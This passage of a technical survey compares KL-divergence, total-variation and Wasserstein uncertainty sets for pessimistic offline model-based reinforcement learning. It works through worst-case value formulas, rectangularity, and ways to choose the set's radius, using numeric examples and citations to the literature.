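KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under Q. If Q is fitted by counting, it gives zero probability to every next state that never followed the state-action pair in the dataset, so the constraint excludes any P in which such a state is possible. P can still give zero probability to recorded outcomes. If P makes one outcome x certain, KL(P ‖ Q) is log(1/Q(x)), which is 2.3 nats when Q(x) is 10%.

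The likelihood set does the reverse. Every recorded outcome stays possible, because KL(Q ‖ P) would otherwise be infinite, but the adversary may add outcomes that the data do not contain. Suppose it moves probability r onto an unseen outcome and scales all the others by 1 − r. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σₓ Q(x) log( Q(x) / ((1 − r)Q(x)) ) = −log(1 − r),

so r can be at most 1 − e^(−ε). At ε = 0.05 this is 4.9%.

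If an outcome has probability r, N independent tries all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, which equals e^(−Nε) at the largest allowed r. With N = 100 and ε = 0.03, the adversary can give an unseen outcome a probability of up to 3.0%, and 100 tries would all miss an outcome that likely with probability 5%. With these values, the likelihood set therefore gives the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of an outcome that has never been observed.

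The relative entropy set has no such property. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 1% and the state-action pair occurs 100 times in the dataset. With probability 37%, the outcome never occurs in the data. Q then assigns it zero probability, and the true model lies outside the relative entropy set however large ε is, so the worst-case value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. If a pair is recorded only once, the fitted model predicts the recorded next state with certainty and the set contains only Q, so there is no pessimism where the data are scarcest. Adding a small artificial count to every outcome before fitting removes the zeros, but the worst case then depends on the size of that count.

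Neural-network models usually predict a Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability density to every next state, so neither direction of the KL divergence rules anything out completely. The direction still affects how spread out the candidates can be. A candidate with the same mean as Q but twice the standard deviation has KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.81 and KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.32. For a candidate with half the standard deviation, the two values are swapped. The likelihood set more readily admits models with wider predictive distributions than the fitted one.

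Chen and colleagues use the likelihood direction, and so, as shown below, does Uehara and Sun's likelihood-ratio method in finite environments. The relative entropy direction is common in work on policies that must keep working when their environment changes. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) use it in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, as do *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) and *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In such work, Q often stands for the training environment, and it may be reasonable to assume that an event that is impossible in training stays impossible after a modest change. That assumption is much harder to defend when Q is an estimate from limited data.

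### Tilting towards bad outcomes

The relative entropy set has the tidier solution. For any number β > 0, define a tilted version of Q,

P_β(x) = Q(x) e^(−v(x)/β) / Z_β, where Z_β = E_Q[ e^(−v/β) ].

Tilting multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that falls exponentially with its value, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A large β barely changes Q, while a small β moves nearly all the probability onto the worst recorded outcome. Writing out KL(P ‖ P_β) and rearranging gives, for every P,

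E_P[v] + β KL(P ‖ Q) = β KL(P ‖ P_β) − β log Z_β.

The first term on the right is never negative, and KL(P ‖ Q) is at most ε for any P in the set. Therefore

E_P[v] ≥ −β log Z_β − βε.

This holds for every β, so the best bound comes from the β that makes the right-hand side largest. The bound is exact when P = P_β and β is such that the tilted distribution uses up the whole budget, KL(P_β ‖ Q) = ε. Hence

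min E_P[v] = max_{β ≥ 0} { −β log E_Q[ e^(−v/β) ] − βε }.

If the budget is large enough to allow a model that gives the worst recorded outcome probability 1, the maximum is at β = 0, and the formula's limit as β → 0 is that outcome's value.

The search is now over one number, β, instead of all distributions. The function to maximise is concave, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the best β quickly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, derived this formula for sets of transition probabilities and bounded the number of halvings. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that halving works only if each state-action pair has a single KL limit, because several limits on the same pair would each need their own β.

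The tilted form also suggests a way to sample from the worst-case model without computing its distribution explicitly. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) estimates this model by resampling the simulator's next states. The agent draws several candidate next states and keeps one at random, with a higher probability of keeping those with lower values. This requires a simulator that can repeat the same step many times, and the only one an offline agent has is its learned model.

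For a small radius, the optimal β is large, and expanding the logarithm gives

−β log E_Q[ e^(−v/β) ] ≈ E_Q[v] − Var_Q[v] / (2β).

Subtracting βε and maximising over β gives β = √(Var_Q[v]/(2ε)) and

min E_P[v] ≈ E_Q[v] − √( 2ε · Var_Q[v] ).

The adversary lowers the value by √(2ε) standard deviations of the next state's value. At ε = 0.05 this is about a third of a standard deviation. If all next states have about the same value under the fitted model, the adversary lowers the policy's value by almost nothing, even if the model spreads its probability widely over those states.

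Iyengar derived a similar expression for a simpler set, in which the chi-square divergence Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) is at most t. As long as no probability reaches zero, the worst-case expected value over that set is exactly the mean under Q minus √(t · Var_Q[v]). A small relative entropy set therefore behaves like a chi-square set with t = 2ε.

### The same budget in both directions

The likelihood set also reduces to a one-variable search, but the weights have a different shape. When only recorded outcomes matter, the worst distribution is

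P(x) = c · Q(x) / (v(x) − m),

where m is a number below the lowest value and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering m brings P closer to Q. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2011), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, solved the mirror-image problem of making the expected value as high as possible, and found that Newton's method needs only a few steps. For small ε and no unseen outcomes, the approximation is again the mean minus √(2ε · Var_Q[v]).

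Suppose an action has a fitted success probability of 0.9, and success is worth 10 and failure 0. Its fitted value is 9. With ε = 0.05, the relative entropy set allows a success probability as low as 0.793, so the worst-case value is about 7.93. The optimal β is 11.7. The likelihood set allows 0.780, so its worst-case value is about 7.80. The approximation gives 8.05 for both, so at this radius it underestimates the reduction in value by roughly a tenth for the relative entropy set and a fifth for the likelihood set.

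The relative entropy set can also give the lower value. If success has a fitted probability of 0.1, the fitted value is 1, and the same radius lowers it to 0.21 in the relative entropy set and 0.31 in the likelihood set. At a given radius, the likelihood set allows a larger increase in the probability of a rare outcome, while the relative entropy set allows a larger decrease. The likelihood set therefore gives the lower value for a policy that nearly always works, and the relative entropy set does so for a policy that relies on a rare success.

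The gap is much wider if an outcome worse than failure is possible. For example, there could be a third outcome, worth −100, that has never occurred. The relative entropy set excludes any model that gives this outcome positive probability, so the worst-case value remains 7.93. In the likelihood set, the adversary uses almost all of the allowed divergence to give it a probability of 4.8%, and the worst-case value falls to 3.64. Which value is more sensible depends on whether the third outcome can really happen, and the transition data alone aren't enough to determine that.

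### A likelihood limit is a KL limit

Uehara and Sun's likelihood-ratio set, as mentioned earlier, is identical to a KL set if the environment is finite and the candidates are unrestricted. The proof needs only counts. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the pair (s, a) occurs among the n recorded transitions, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times s′ followed. The maximum-likelihood model is Q(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′)/N(s, a). The gap in average log-likelihood between Q and a candidate P is

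(1/n) Σ_{s,a,s′} N(s, a, s′) log( Q(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) )

= Σ_{s,a} (N(s, a)/n) Σ_{s′} Q(s′ | s, a) log( Q(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) )

= Σ_{s,a} w(s, a) KL( Q(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, a) ),

where w(s, a) = N(s, a)/n is the pair's share of the data. The second line only replaces N(s, a, s′) with N(s, a) · Q(s′ | s, a). A limit of ε on the average log-likelihood gap is therefore a limit of ε on the data-weighted KL(Q ‖ P), and the proof works only for that order of the arguments.

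A radius ε that is cautious for a small dataset would admit quite implausible models for a large one. If the success-or-failure action makes up the whole dataset and occurs 10 times, the data are e^0.5, or about 1.6, times less likely under the worst candidate in the likelihood set than under the fitted model. With 100 occurrences, the factor is e^5, or about 150. Statistical rules for choosing ε therefore shrink it as n grows.

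The identity can fail when the model class cannot reproduce the recorded frequencies. Suppose an action succeeds in 90% of recorded tries, but the class contains only success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The maximum-likelihood choice is 0.8. The log-likelihood gap between 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.19 nats per try, but the KL divergence of 0.6 from 0.8 is 0.09 nats. So with neural networks, Uehara and Sun's set is related to Chen and colleagues' set but not identical to it.

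### A separate limit for each pair

So far the adversary has changed the prediction for one state-action pair. A transition model has a distribution for every pair, and the KL limit can apply to each distribution separately or to all of them together.

If each pair has its own limit, the uncertainty set is rectangular: the adversary's choice at one pair does not restrict its choice at any other. The word describes the shape of the set, a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The best worst-case value satisfies a robust version of the standard Bellman equation,

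V(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ U(s,a)} E_P[V] },

where U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions allowed at that pair. Start with any guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, and repeat. Iyengar proved that each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the values converge to the unique solution. The inner minimum is the one-variable problem derived above.

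Rectangularity would even let the adversary use a different distribution each time the agent returns to the same pair, although the real environment has only one. Iyengar showed that an adversary with this freedom does no more damage than one that must fix its choice in advance if the policy depends only on the current state, as it does for the agents considered here.

Iyengar developed this theory at about the same time as Nilim and El Ghaoui, and full versions of their work appeared in 2005. They worked on robust control of Markov decision processes, the search for policies that still perform well when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Earlier work, starting with Satia and Lave in 1973, had confined the probabilities to polytopes (sets with flat faces) without explaining how to derive these sets from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced KL sets as confidence regions that also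 required little computation, and Iyengar gave a proof that made the role of rectangularity explicit.

Iyengar also tested the method on a problem with 100 states in which the agent had to decide within 10 steps when to stop. With a million recorded transitions and relative entropy sets at the 95% confidence level, the robust policy's value in the fitted model was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's, but its worst-case value was over 2.5 times as high. The worst-case comparison favours the robust policy by construction, because the worst case was taken over the same set that the policy was optimised for. With chi-square sets, robust value iteration took 8.8 seconds for 500 states and 650 seconds for 2,000, compared with 4.7 and 136 seconds for ordinary value iteration.

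### One limit for the whole dataset

The sets of Chen and colleagues and of Uehara and Sun limit only the average divergence over the dataset, so the adversary can stay close to the fitted model at some pairs and move further from it at others. If it changes the model at only one pair, the divergence there can reach ε/w(s, a). With ε = 0.01, that is a full nat for a pair that makes up 1% of the data. If that pair is the success-or-failure action, its success probability can fall from 90% to 24%, whereas a limit of 0.01 at every pair would keep it above 85%. An unseen outcome can receive a probability of up to 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Pairs absent from the dataset have a weight of zero, so the limit does not constrain them. Unless the model class links them to recorded pairs, the adversary can make them lead straight to the worst state.

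It does not always pay to spend everything in one place. For small changes, the damage at a pair grows with the square root of the divergence there, so spreading the budget has an advantage. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that the policy spends at a pair. The adversary does most damage when the divergence at each pair is proportional to

( d(s, a) / w(s, a) )² · Var_Q[v].

If a state-action pair is ten times as frequent under the policy as in the data, it receives a hundred times the divergence of an equally variable pair whose two frequencies are equal. The averaged limit thus penalises a policy for visiting pairs that are rare in the data, without an explicit penalty. The coverage coefficient measures the same mismatch between policy and data.

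This flexibility also makes the set hard to optimise over. The worst distribution at one pair depends on how much of the budget the other pairs use, so the robust Bellman equation no longer holds. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010, final version 2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem derived confidence regions from a recorded history and looked for the policy with the best worst case over them. They also proved that even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets, so no efficient algorithm exists for all such sets unless P = NP. The theorem covers polytopes, so it does not show that every averaged KL set is equally hard. But Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) found that only rectangular sets are tractable without assumptions about the rewards. These include sets with a looser kind of rectangularity, in which all actions in a state share one limit.

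One workaround is to replace the averaged set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Every pair then gets the limit ε/w(s, a), as though the adversary could use its whole budget at every pair at once. Nilim and El Ghaoui did essentially this with their likelihood regions. The result is still a valid lower bound, but it can be very loose. If a policy divides its time equally among K similar pairs, each with an equal share of the data, then for small ε the rectangular set lowers the policy's value √K times as much as the averaged set does, or ten times as much with 100 pairs. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) warn in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that policies computed this way are too conservative and may perform poorly on new data.

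There is a strong statistical case for the averaged set. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) studied policies that maximise the long-run average reward in a finite environment, using a single recorded trajectory. They considered all estimates whose probability of exceeding a policy's true value shrinks at a chosen exponential rate as the trajectory gets longer. The least conservative of these is the worst case over a likelihood set that places one limit on the total divergence, with each state-action pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The divergence is KL(Q ‖ P), with the observed frequencies Q first, because if the truth is P, the chance of recording frequencies close to Q after n tries is roughly e^(−n KL(Q ‖ P)). The result is asymptotic and assumes that the agent can find the worst case, so it supports the choice of set but does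 not make the worst case easier to find.

### Total variation and optimistic agents

A total variation set allows any P with TV(P, Q) ≤ τ. The worst case moves probability τ from the best outcomes to the worst possible state, recorded or not. By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation set with τ = √(ε/2) contains both KL sets of radius ε. In the success-or-failure example, τ is 0.158, and the worst-case value is 7.42 if failure is the worst possible outcome, compared with 7.93 and 7.80 for the KL sets.

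The difference is greater for unseen outcomes. After 1,000 tries without a certain outcome, a likelihood set with ε = 0.003 allows it a probability of at most 0.3%. The matching total variation set allows 3.9%, about thirteen times as much. With the number of tries N, the KL limit falls as 1/N, as the evidence warrants, while the total variation limit falls only as 1/√N.

Filippi and colleagues studied this contrast for agents that explore. Their algorithm, KL-UCRL, uses a likelihood set at every state-action pair but takes the best case over it instead of the worst. Optimism suits such agents because they can try an action and correct their estimate. The radius at each pair is C/N(s, a) for a constant C. With C = nε, the radius becomes ε/w(s, a), which gives the rectangular set described above, so optimistic and pessimistic methods can use the same set.

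Filippi and colleagues compared KL-UCRL with UCRL2, a similar algorithm that uses total variation. In one test, an agent had to swim against the current through a river of six states to reach a large reward. Averaged over 20 runs, KL-UCRL lost less reward while learning in this test, in a second standard test, and in randomly generated environments with few connections between states. The proven bounds for the two algorithms are of the same order, so they do not explain the advantage. The researchers attribute much of it to the fact that UCRL2 keeps planning as if it could jump to the most valuable state, even when that jump is impossible, while KL-UCRL eventually stops doing so.

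Reversing one of their examples shows when a pessimist ignores an unseen outcome. Suppose the recorded outcomes are worth 3, with probability 0.3, and 2, with probability 0.7, and an unseen outcome is worth 1. Once ε falls below 0.045, the adversary lowers the expected value most by moving probability from the outcome worth 3 to the one worth 2, and it gives the unseen outcome none. With a total variation set, the adversary always gives the unseen outcome some probability, however small τ is. With the likelihood set, a worse unseen outcome keeps some probability at smaller values of ε. The one worth −100 in the success-or-failure example gets none only when ε falls below about 0.0004.

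The other version of Uehara and Sun's method limits the average squared total variation, which also affects rare pairs differently. The squared distance is at most 1, so a pair is unconstrained if its share of the data is at most ξ. With ξ = 0.01 and a million transitions, the adversary could ignore 10,000 recorded outcomes of a single pair. Under an averaged KL limit, it could never assign zero probability to an outcome in the data.

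### When nearby states count as similar

Neither KL divergence nor total variation depends on how far apart two next states are. Suppose a fitted model predicts with certainty that a robot's foot will land at 1.00 m, and a candidate predicts 1.01 m with certainty. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions and the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the predictions hardly differ. The Wasserstein distance is 1 cm, because it measures how much probability has to move and how far. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that total variation and Wasserstein sets, unlike KL sets, can include candidates that assign probability to outcomes with zero probability under the fitted model.

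For Gaussian models, a KL limit of ε lets the adversary shift the predicted mean by at most √(2ε) standard deviations if the spread stays the same. At ε = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1 mm, the largest shift is about 0.3 mm. If the model's mean were wrong by a centimetre despite this small standard deviation, the set would give almost no protection. The same difficulty arises in nearly deterministic environments, and Herremans and colleagues add a little noise to the agent's actions because their KL set would otherwise not be well defined.

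Wasserstein sets, which the offline method ROMI uses, handle small shifts well but need a meaningful distance between states. That distance is easy to choose for positions in metres but much harder for a state that mixes joint angles, speeds and temperatures. A 5% chance of reaching a terrible state also uses more of the Wasserstein limit the farther away that state is. In the likelihood set, an unseen outcome with a probability of 5% uses 0.05 nats of the limit wherever it lies.

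## How the radius of the set is chosen

The lower bound behind pessimism holds if the set U contains the true model P, and a radius larger than this requires only makes the agent more cautious. The radius ε should therefore be the smallest for which U contains P with a stated probability, say 95%. If P were known, one could find this radius by generating many datasets from P, fitting a model to each, and finding the data-weighted KL divergence that 95% of the fits stay below. The agent doesn't know P, so it needs either a bound that holds for every possible P or an approximation that becomes accurate with enough data.

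### Radii from the size of the model class

For a finite class of models, Uehara and Sun set the threshold of either version of their method to

c₁ ln(c₂|𝓜|/α) / n,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that they leave unspecified. The constant inside the logarithm hardly matters. With a million candidates and α = 5%, multiplying c₂ by ten raises the logarithm from 16.8 to 19.1. The constant in front matters much more, because a threshold ten times as large takes ten times as much data to bring back down. For small KL sets, the reduction in value grows with the square root of the radius, so the agent would also be about three times as pessimistic. The formula thus shows how the radius should shrink as data accumulate, but not where it should start. In the likelihood-ratio version, c₁ = c₂ = 1 is enough to keep P in the set, by the argument given earlier for Lemma 7. The total variation version has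 no such simple value.

For infinite classes, the number of free parameters replaces ln|𝓜|. In a finite environment with unrestricted transition probabilities, the threshold is proportional to |S|²|A| ln(n|S||A|)/n. If every transition probability is a weighted sum of d known features, the threshold is proportional to d/n times a logarithmic factor. A more structured model class therefore allows a smaller set with the same data.

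### One pair with a hundred samples

A single state-action pair shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose the pair occurs N = 100 times in the dataset and has K = 3 possible outcomes, and the set should contain the true distribution with probability 95%.

For small differences between Q and P, KL(Q ‖ P) is close to ½ Σₓ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x). The classical approximation multiplies this by 2N, which gives Pearson's statistic for testing whether a sample fits a distribution. For large N, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With K = 3 and N = 100, the 95% point is 5.99, so the radius is 5.99/200, or 0.030 nats. The approximation is least reliable when some outcomes are rare.

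*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound that holds for every N and every P. The proof starts with two outcomes, where the probability that KL(Q ‖ P) reaches ε is at most 2e^(−Nε). The constant 2 cannot be reduced in general, because a fair coin tossed N times comes up all heads or all tails with probability 2 · 2^(−N), and in both cases the divergence is exactly ln 2. For K > 2 outcomes, the proof separates one outcome from the rest and splits the divergence into two parts, one for how often that outcome occurs and one for the distribution among the remaining K − 1. Repeating this step reduces the problem to two outcomes. The resulting bound is e^(−Nε) times a sum that depends on N and K. For N = 100 and K = 3, the sum is 55.7, which gives a radius of 0.070.

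The sum is awkward to use, so Mardia and colleagues also give simpler versions. The one that Chen and colleagues use is

C₁K (C₀N/K)^(K/2) e^(−Nε), with C₀ ≈ 3.20 and C₁ ≈ 2.93.

It holds for K between 3 and C₀N/e + 2, which is about 119 here. Setting it to 5% gives ε = 0.12.

For example, suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 and occur in 60%, 30% and 10% of the samples. The fitted value is 7.5, and the worst-case values over the likelihood set are as follows.

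| Source of the radius | Radius (nats) | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square approximation | 0.030 | 6.61 |
| Mardia and colleagues, full sum | 0.070 | 6.09 |
| Older bound (the method of types) | 0.115 | 5.65 |
| Mardia and colleagues, simplified | 0.12 | 5.59 |

The simplified bound is slightly worse here than the older one that the full theorem improves on. It sets ε to 0.12, four times the chi-square radius. This has about the same effect as discarding three quarters of the data, since the chi-square radius would also be 0.12 with 25 samples.

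For a given sample size, the radius cannot be arbitrarily small if the set is to contain the true distribution P reliably. Mardia and colleagues cite a result that, when P is uniform over K outcomes and there are at least 15 samples per outcome, the expected divergence is at least about (K − 1)/(2N), where N is the number of samples. They also show that the divergence varies little around its mean when K is large. With 100 outcomes and 1,500 samples, the mean is about 0.033 and the standard deviation about 0.005. The true distribution is therefore almost never close to the centre of the set, and most of the radius covers estimation error that is almost certain to occur.

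### From single pairs to a whole dataset

Chen and colleagues build their radius for finite environments from the simplified bound. Let u be the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data, N_max the largest number of times any of them occurs, and α the allowed probability that the set misses P. Their Theorem 3.2, restated with this α, gives

ε = (u/n) · ln( C₁K (C₀N_max/K)^(K/2) · u/α ).

Each pair's limit fails with probability at most α/u, so all u limits hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The limit for a pair that occurs N(s, a) times is a logarithm divided by N(s, a). The averaged divergence weights each pair by N(s, a)/n, so N(s, a) cancels and every pair contributes the logarithm divided by n. Adding the u terms gives the formula, with N_max inside the logarithm so that it covers all pairs.

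In an environment with 20 states, 2 actions and known rewards, 10,000 evenly spread transitions give 250 samples of each of the 40 state-action pairs. The theorem then gives ε = 0.19 at α = 5%. The chi-square approximation for the whole dataset has 40 × 19 = 760 degrees of freedom and gives 0.041. The theorem's value is larger partly because it requires every pair to meet its own limit, whereas the set constrains only the average, in which small errors at some pairs offset large ones at others. Uehara and Sun's threshold for the same environment, with their unspecified constants set to 1, is 1.27. The two kinds of set coincide here, so the three values are directly comparable. By the square-root rule, the largest implies more than five times as much pessimism as the smallest.

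For continuous environments, Chen and colleagues assume that the next state, with d coordinates, and the reward follow independent normal distributions at each pair. For one coordinate with true mean μ and variance σ², and fitted values μ̂ and σ̂², the divergence is

½ [ σ̂²/σ² − ln(σ̂²/σ²) − 1 + (μ̂ − μ)²/σ² ].

Both sources of error have known distributions. N(μ̂ − μ)²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and Nσ̂²/σ² follows one with N − 1. Standard limits on the tails of these distributions show that the divergence is of order ln(1/α′)/N, except with probability α′. Adding up the coordinates and averaging over the pairs leads to Theorem 3.3,

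ε = O( (u d²/n) · ln(u d/α) ),

which holds as the number of samples at every pair goes to infinity.

The factor of d² is larger than the argument requires. The limit for one coordinate has no factor of d outside the logarithm, but the printed proof multiplies it by d + 1 before summing over the d + 1 coordinates. Without that extra factor, the radius grows in proportion to d, as expected with two fitted parameters per coordinate. The theorem is still true, but for a robot whose state has 17 coordinates, its radius is 18 times larger than necessary.

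### When no state-action pair occurs twice

All these radii shrink because the same pair occurs many times. In a continuous space, a robot almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds, so nearly every recorded pair is new. As a result, u/n stays near 1 however much data the agent has.

The tabular formula can wrongly make the set grow as data arrive. With three outcomes and every pair recorded once, it gives a radius of 12.2 nats for a thousand transitions and 19.1 for a million, because the logarithm still contains u. A sharper inequality would not help much. If the true next state is equally likely to be any of K outcomes, a model fitted to one sample gives the recorded outcome probability 1, and its divergence from the truth is ln K at every pair. A set with a radius below ln K therefore excludes the true model. With K = 20, ln K is 3.0 nats, which is enough for the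 adversary to assign 95% probability to an unseen outcome at every pair.

The Gaussian theorem does not apply here because it requires many samples at each pair. With a single sample, the fitted variance is zero, so −ln(σ̂²/σ²) is infinite and no finite radius is large enough.

A neural network avoids the infinity by using one set of parameters for all pairs, but the theorem's proof fits each pair separately and doesn't cover such sharing. Counting parameters gives a rough idea of what a statistical radius might be. The networks in *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) have four layers of 200 hidden units each, or about 130,000 parameters for a simulated robot with 17 state coordinates and 6 motor commands. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the class is finite, and the logarithm of its size is about 2.9 million. With a million transitions, the finite-class radius is 2.9 nats. The chi-square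 approximation, with one degree of freedom per parameter, gives about 0.07 nats. That approximation assumes that the data determine every parameter, but many settings of a neural network's parameters give the same predictions. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 40, and there is no accepted rule for choosing between them.

### Bayesian sets

A Bayesian agent updates a prior distribution over transition models with the data. It can then draw many models from the posterior and choose the smallest radius for which the set contains 95% of them. This radius is a quantile computed for the observed data, whereas the earlier approach uses an inequality that must hold for the least favourable P. In the three-outcome example, with a uniform prior over distributions, the radius would be close to the chi-square value of 0.030.

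Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, showed that a Bayesian set can be smaller still. Pessimism requires a lower bound on a policy's value, which holds if the set contains some model at least as bad for that policy as the true model, even if the true model is outside the set. They therefore choose the size and position of the set so that the bound holds with the required probability.

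When the values of the next states are fixed in advance, a KL set can be smaller than a 95% confidence region for the distribution and still give a valid 95% lower bound on the average value. A one-sided 95% limit on an average lies 1.64 standard errors below the estimate, and a small KL set of radius ε lowers the value by √(2ε) standard deviations. With 100 samples, these match at ε = 0.0135, less than half the chi-square radius for three outcomes. With three outcomes, a set of this size contains the true distribution only about 74% of the time, but its lower bound is valid 95% of the time. The advantage grows with the number of outcomes, because a 95% confidence region lowers the value by 2.4 standard errors with three outcomes and by 11.1 with a hundred, whereas the limit on a single average stays at 1.64.

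In planning, however, the values of the next states depend on the policy, which depends on the data. A set that fits one list of values may not give a valid bound for another. Petrik and Russel's method therefore enlarges the set to cover further value functions that planning produces. The prior is a second limitation. The 95% refers to models drawn from the prior, so the stated confidence is misleading if the prior gives too little probability to the true environment.

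Uehara and Sun also propose a Bayesian algorithm that has no radius. It repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and slightly improves the policy in that model. Its guarantee limits the average shortfall over environments drawn from the prior, so the algorithm can do badly in an environment that is improbable enough under that prior.

### Choosing the degree of pessimism in practice

Chen and colleagues fix the radius at 10 nats for all tasks in their experiments instead of setting it from their theorems. For a Gaussian model, this is enough to shift one coordinate of every predicted next state by about 4.5 standard deviations. It can't be read as a confidence level for the recorded environment, because it is several times larger than the radius that even the crude estimate based on the number of network parameters suggests for a million transitions.

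Rigter and colleagues' method, RAMBO, has no explicit radius. It trains the model to minimise λ times the policy's value minus the average log-probability of the recorded transitions. The adversarial weight λ determines how much accuracy on the data the model may give up to lower the value. For one pair and a small λ, the small-radius formula shows what this weight implies. A divergence of ε costs ε in fit and lowers the value by √(2ε · Var_Q[v]), so the best trade-off is at

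ε = λ² · Var_Q[v] / 2.

Doubling all rewards at the same λ therefore quadruples the implied radius. RAMBO reduces this dependence on reward scale by normalising the value differences used in training. The formula also doesn't include the sample size n. A radius based on sampling error shrinks as 1/n, so λ would have to shrink as 1/√n to match it.

Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset: λ = 0.0003 with imagined runs of two steps, the same λ with five steps, and λ = 0 with five steps. For the main results, they ran each setting five times, tested the policies in the real environment, and reported the best setting. They describe this as the most common practice for such algorithms, but it uses access to the environment that an offline agent is supposed to lack. The best setting had λ = 0, meaning no adversarial training, on 4 of the 12 locomotion datasets and 4 of the 6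 maze datasets.

Their offline variant instead chooses among the same three settings using a rule based on the size and stability of the agent's Q-values during training. A Q-value is the estimated return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Too large a λ can make training unstable and drive the Q-values to extremely negative numbers, and the rule can detect that kind of failure without interacting with the real environment. But moderate, steady Q-values can still be wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the dataset.

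Using the offline rule instead of tuning in the real environment lowered the total score on the locomotion datasets from 826.2 to 785.5. An expert scores about 100 on each of these datasets. On the mazes, the total fell from 67.0 to 37.8. On four locomotion datasets, including all three that contain random behaviour, only one of the two methods set λ to zero. The three datasets with random behaviour account for 23.9 of the 40.7 points lost on locomotion.

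The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from real testing. For real testing, Rigter and colleagues used the same runs to choose the best of three averages and to report it, but they reran the offline choices with new random seeds. This selection effect, known as the optimizer's curse, would inflate the locomotion total by roughly 36 points if the three settings were equally good on every dataset, given the reported variation between runs. The actual inflation is probably smaller because the settings clearly differ on some datasets, but the offline rule's true loss may still be smaller than the gap between the totals.

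### Sampling error and changes in the environment

A radius of 10 nats is easier to understand if it allows for an expected change in the environment as well as error in estimating it. Chen and colleagues test policies in environments with added noise that was absent from the data, and they find that the best radius increases with the noise.

The right radius depends on whether the set is meant to cover sampling error or changes in the environment. Sampling error falls as the dataset grows, so its radius should go to zero. Changes such as wear in a robot's motors don't depend on the size of the dataset, so a radius for them has to come from knowledge of where the policy will run. A set calibrated only for sampling error gives a guarantee that is limited to the environment where the data was recorded.

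An agent can protect itself against both by taking the minimum twice. It considers every model within ε of the fitted one, and around each of these every environment within a further divergence ω. For small radii and a single pair, the reductions in value add up, so the two minima together act like one set of radius

(√ε + √ω)².

With ε = 0.03 and ω = 0.05, the combined radius is about 0.16, twice ε + ω. A hundred times as much data would reduce ε to 0.0003 and the combined radius to 0.058. No amount of data would bring the radius below 0.05.

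Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, analysed this double problem for finite environments. They use a relative entropy set at each state-action pair for the possible change, and subtract a penalty from the worst-case values to allow for sampling error. To come within η of the best robust policy, their method needs a number of samples proportional to

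|S| · C / ( p_min · ω² · η² ),

multiplied by a power of the effective horizon and by logarithms. Here C measures how well the data cover the best robust policy in the altered environments, and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability that matters for that policy. Halving η takes four times as much data. If the rarest relevant outcome has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the requirement rises tenfold, because a relative entropy adversary can make a rare bad outcome much more likely, but only if the outcome appears in the data.

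The formula goes to infinity as the radius ω goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary offline learning. This growth comes more from the method of proof than from any real difficulty. Shi and Chi also proved a lower bound for all methods, which matches their result up to powers of the horizon for a range of radii. For small ω, the lower bound shows that the robust problem is at least as hard as the ordinary one.

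Blanchet and colleagues, in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take both minima explicitly and extend the theory beyond finite environments to some kernel and neural-network models. Their shortfall shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is now the number of recorded trajectories. The coverage requirement is stricter than in the ordinary case because the data must represent the states that the best robust policy would visit in every altered environment the set allows. For example, if worn motors would make a robot stumble into positions it never reached when new, the dataset must contain those positions, or the model class must link them to positions the dataset does contain.

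### When the true model is outside the class

Every statistical radius above relies on the model class containing P. When it doesn't, collecting more data can turn a valid lower bound into an invalid one. In the earlier example, an action is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the class contains only the success probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, while the true probability is 0.72. The finite-class radius for two candidates at α = 5% is 3.7/N. With 100 tries, the radius is 0.037, and about 70% of the time the set still contains 0.6, so the worst-case value is 6, below the true value of 7.2. With 10,000 tries, the radius is 0.0004, and the set almost always contains only 0.8, so the worst-case value is 8, above the true value.

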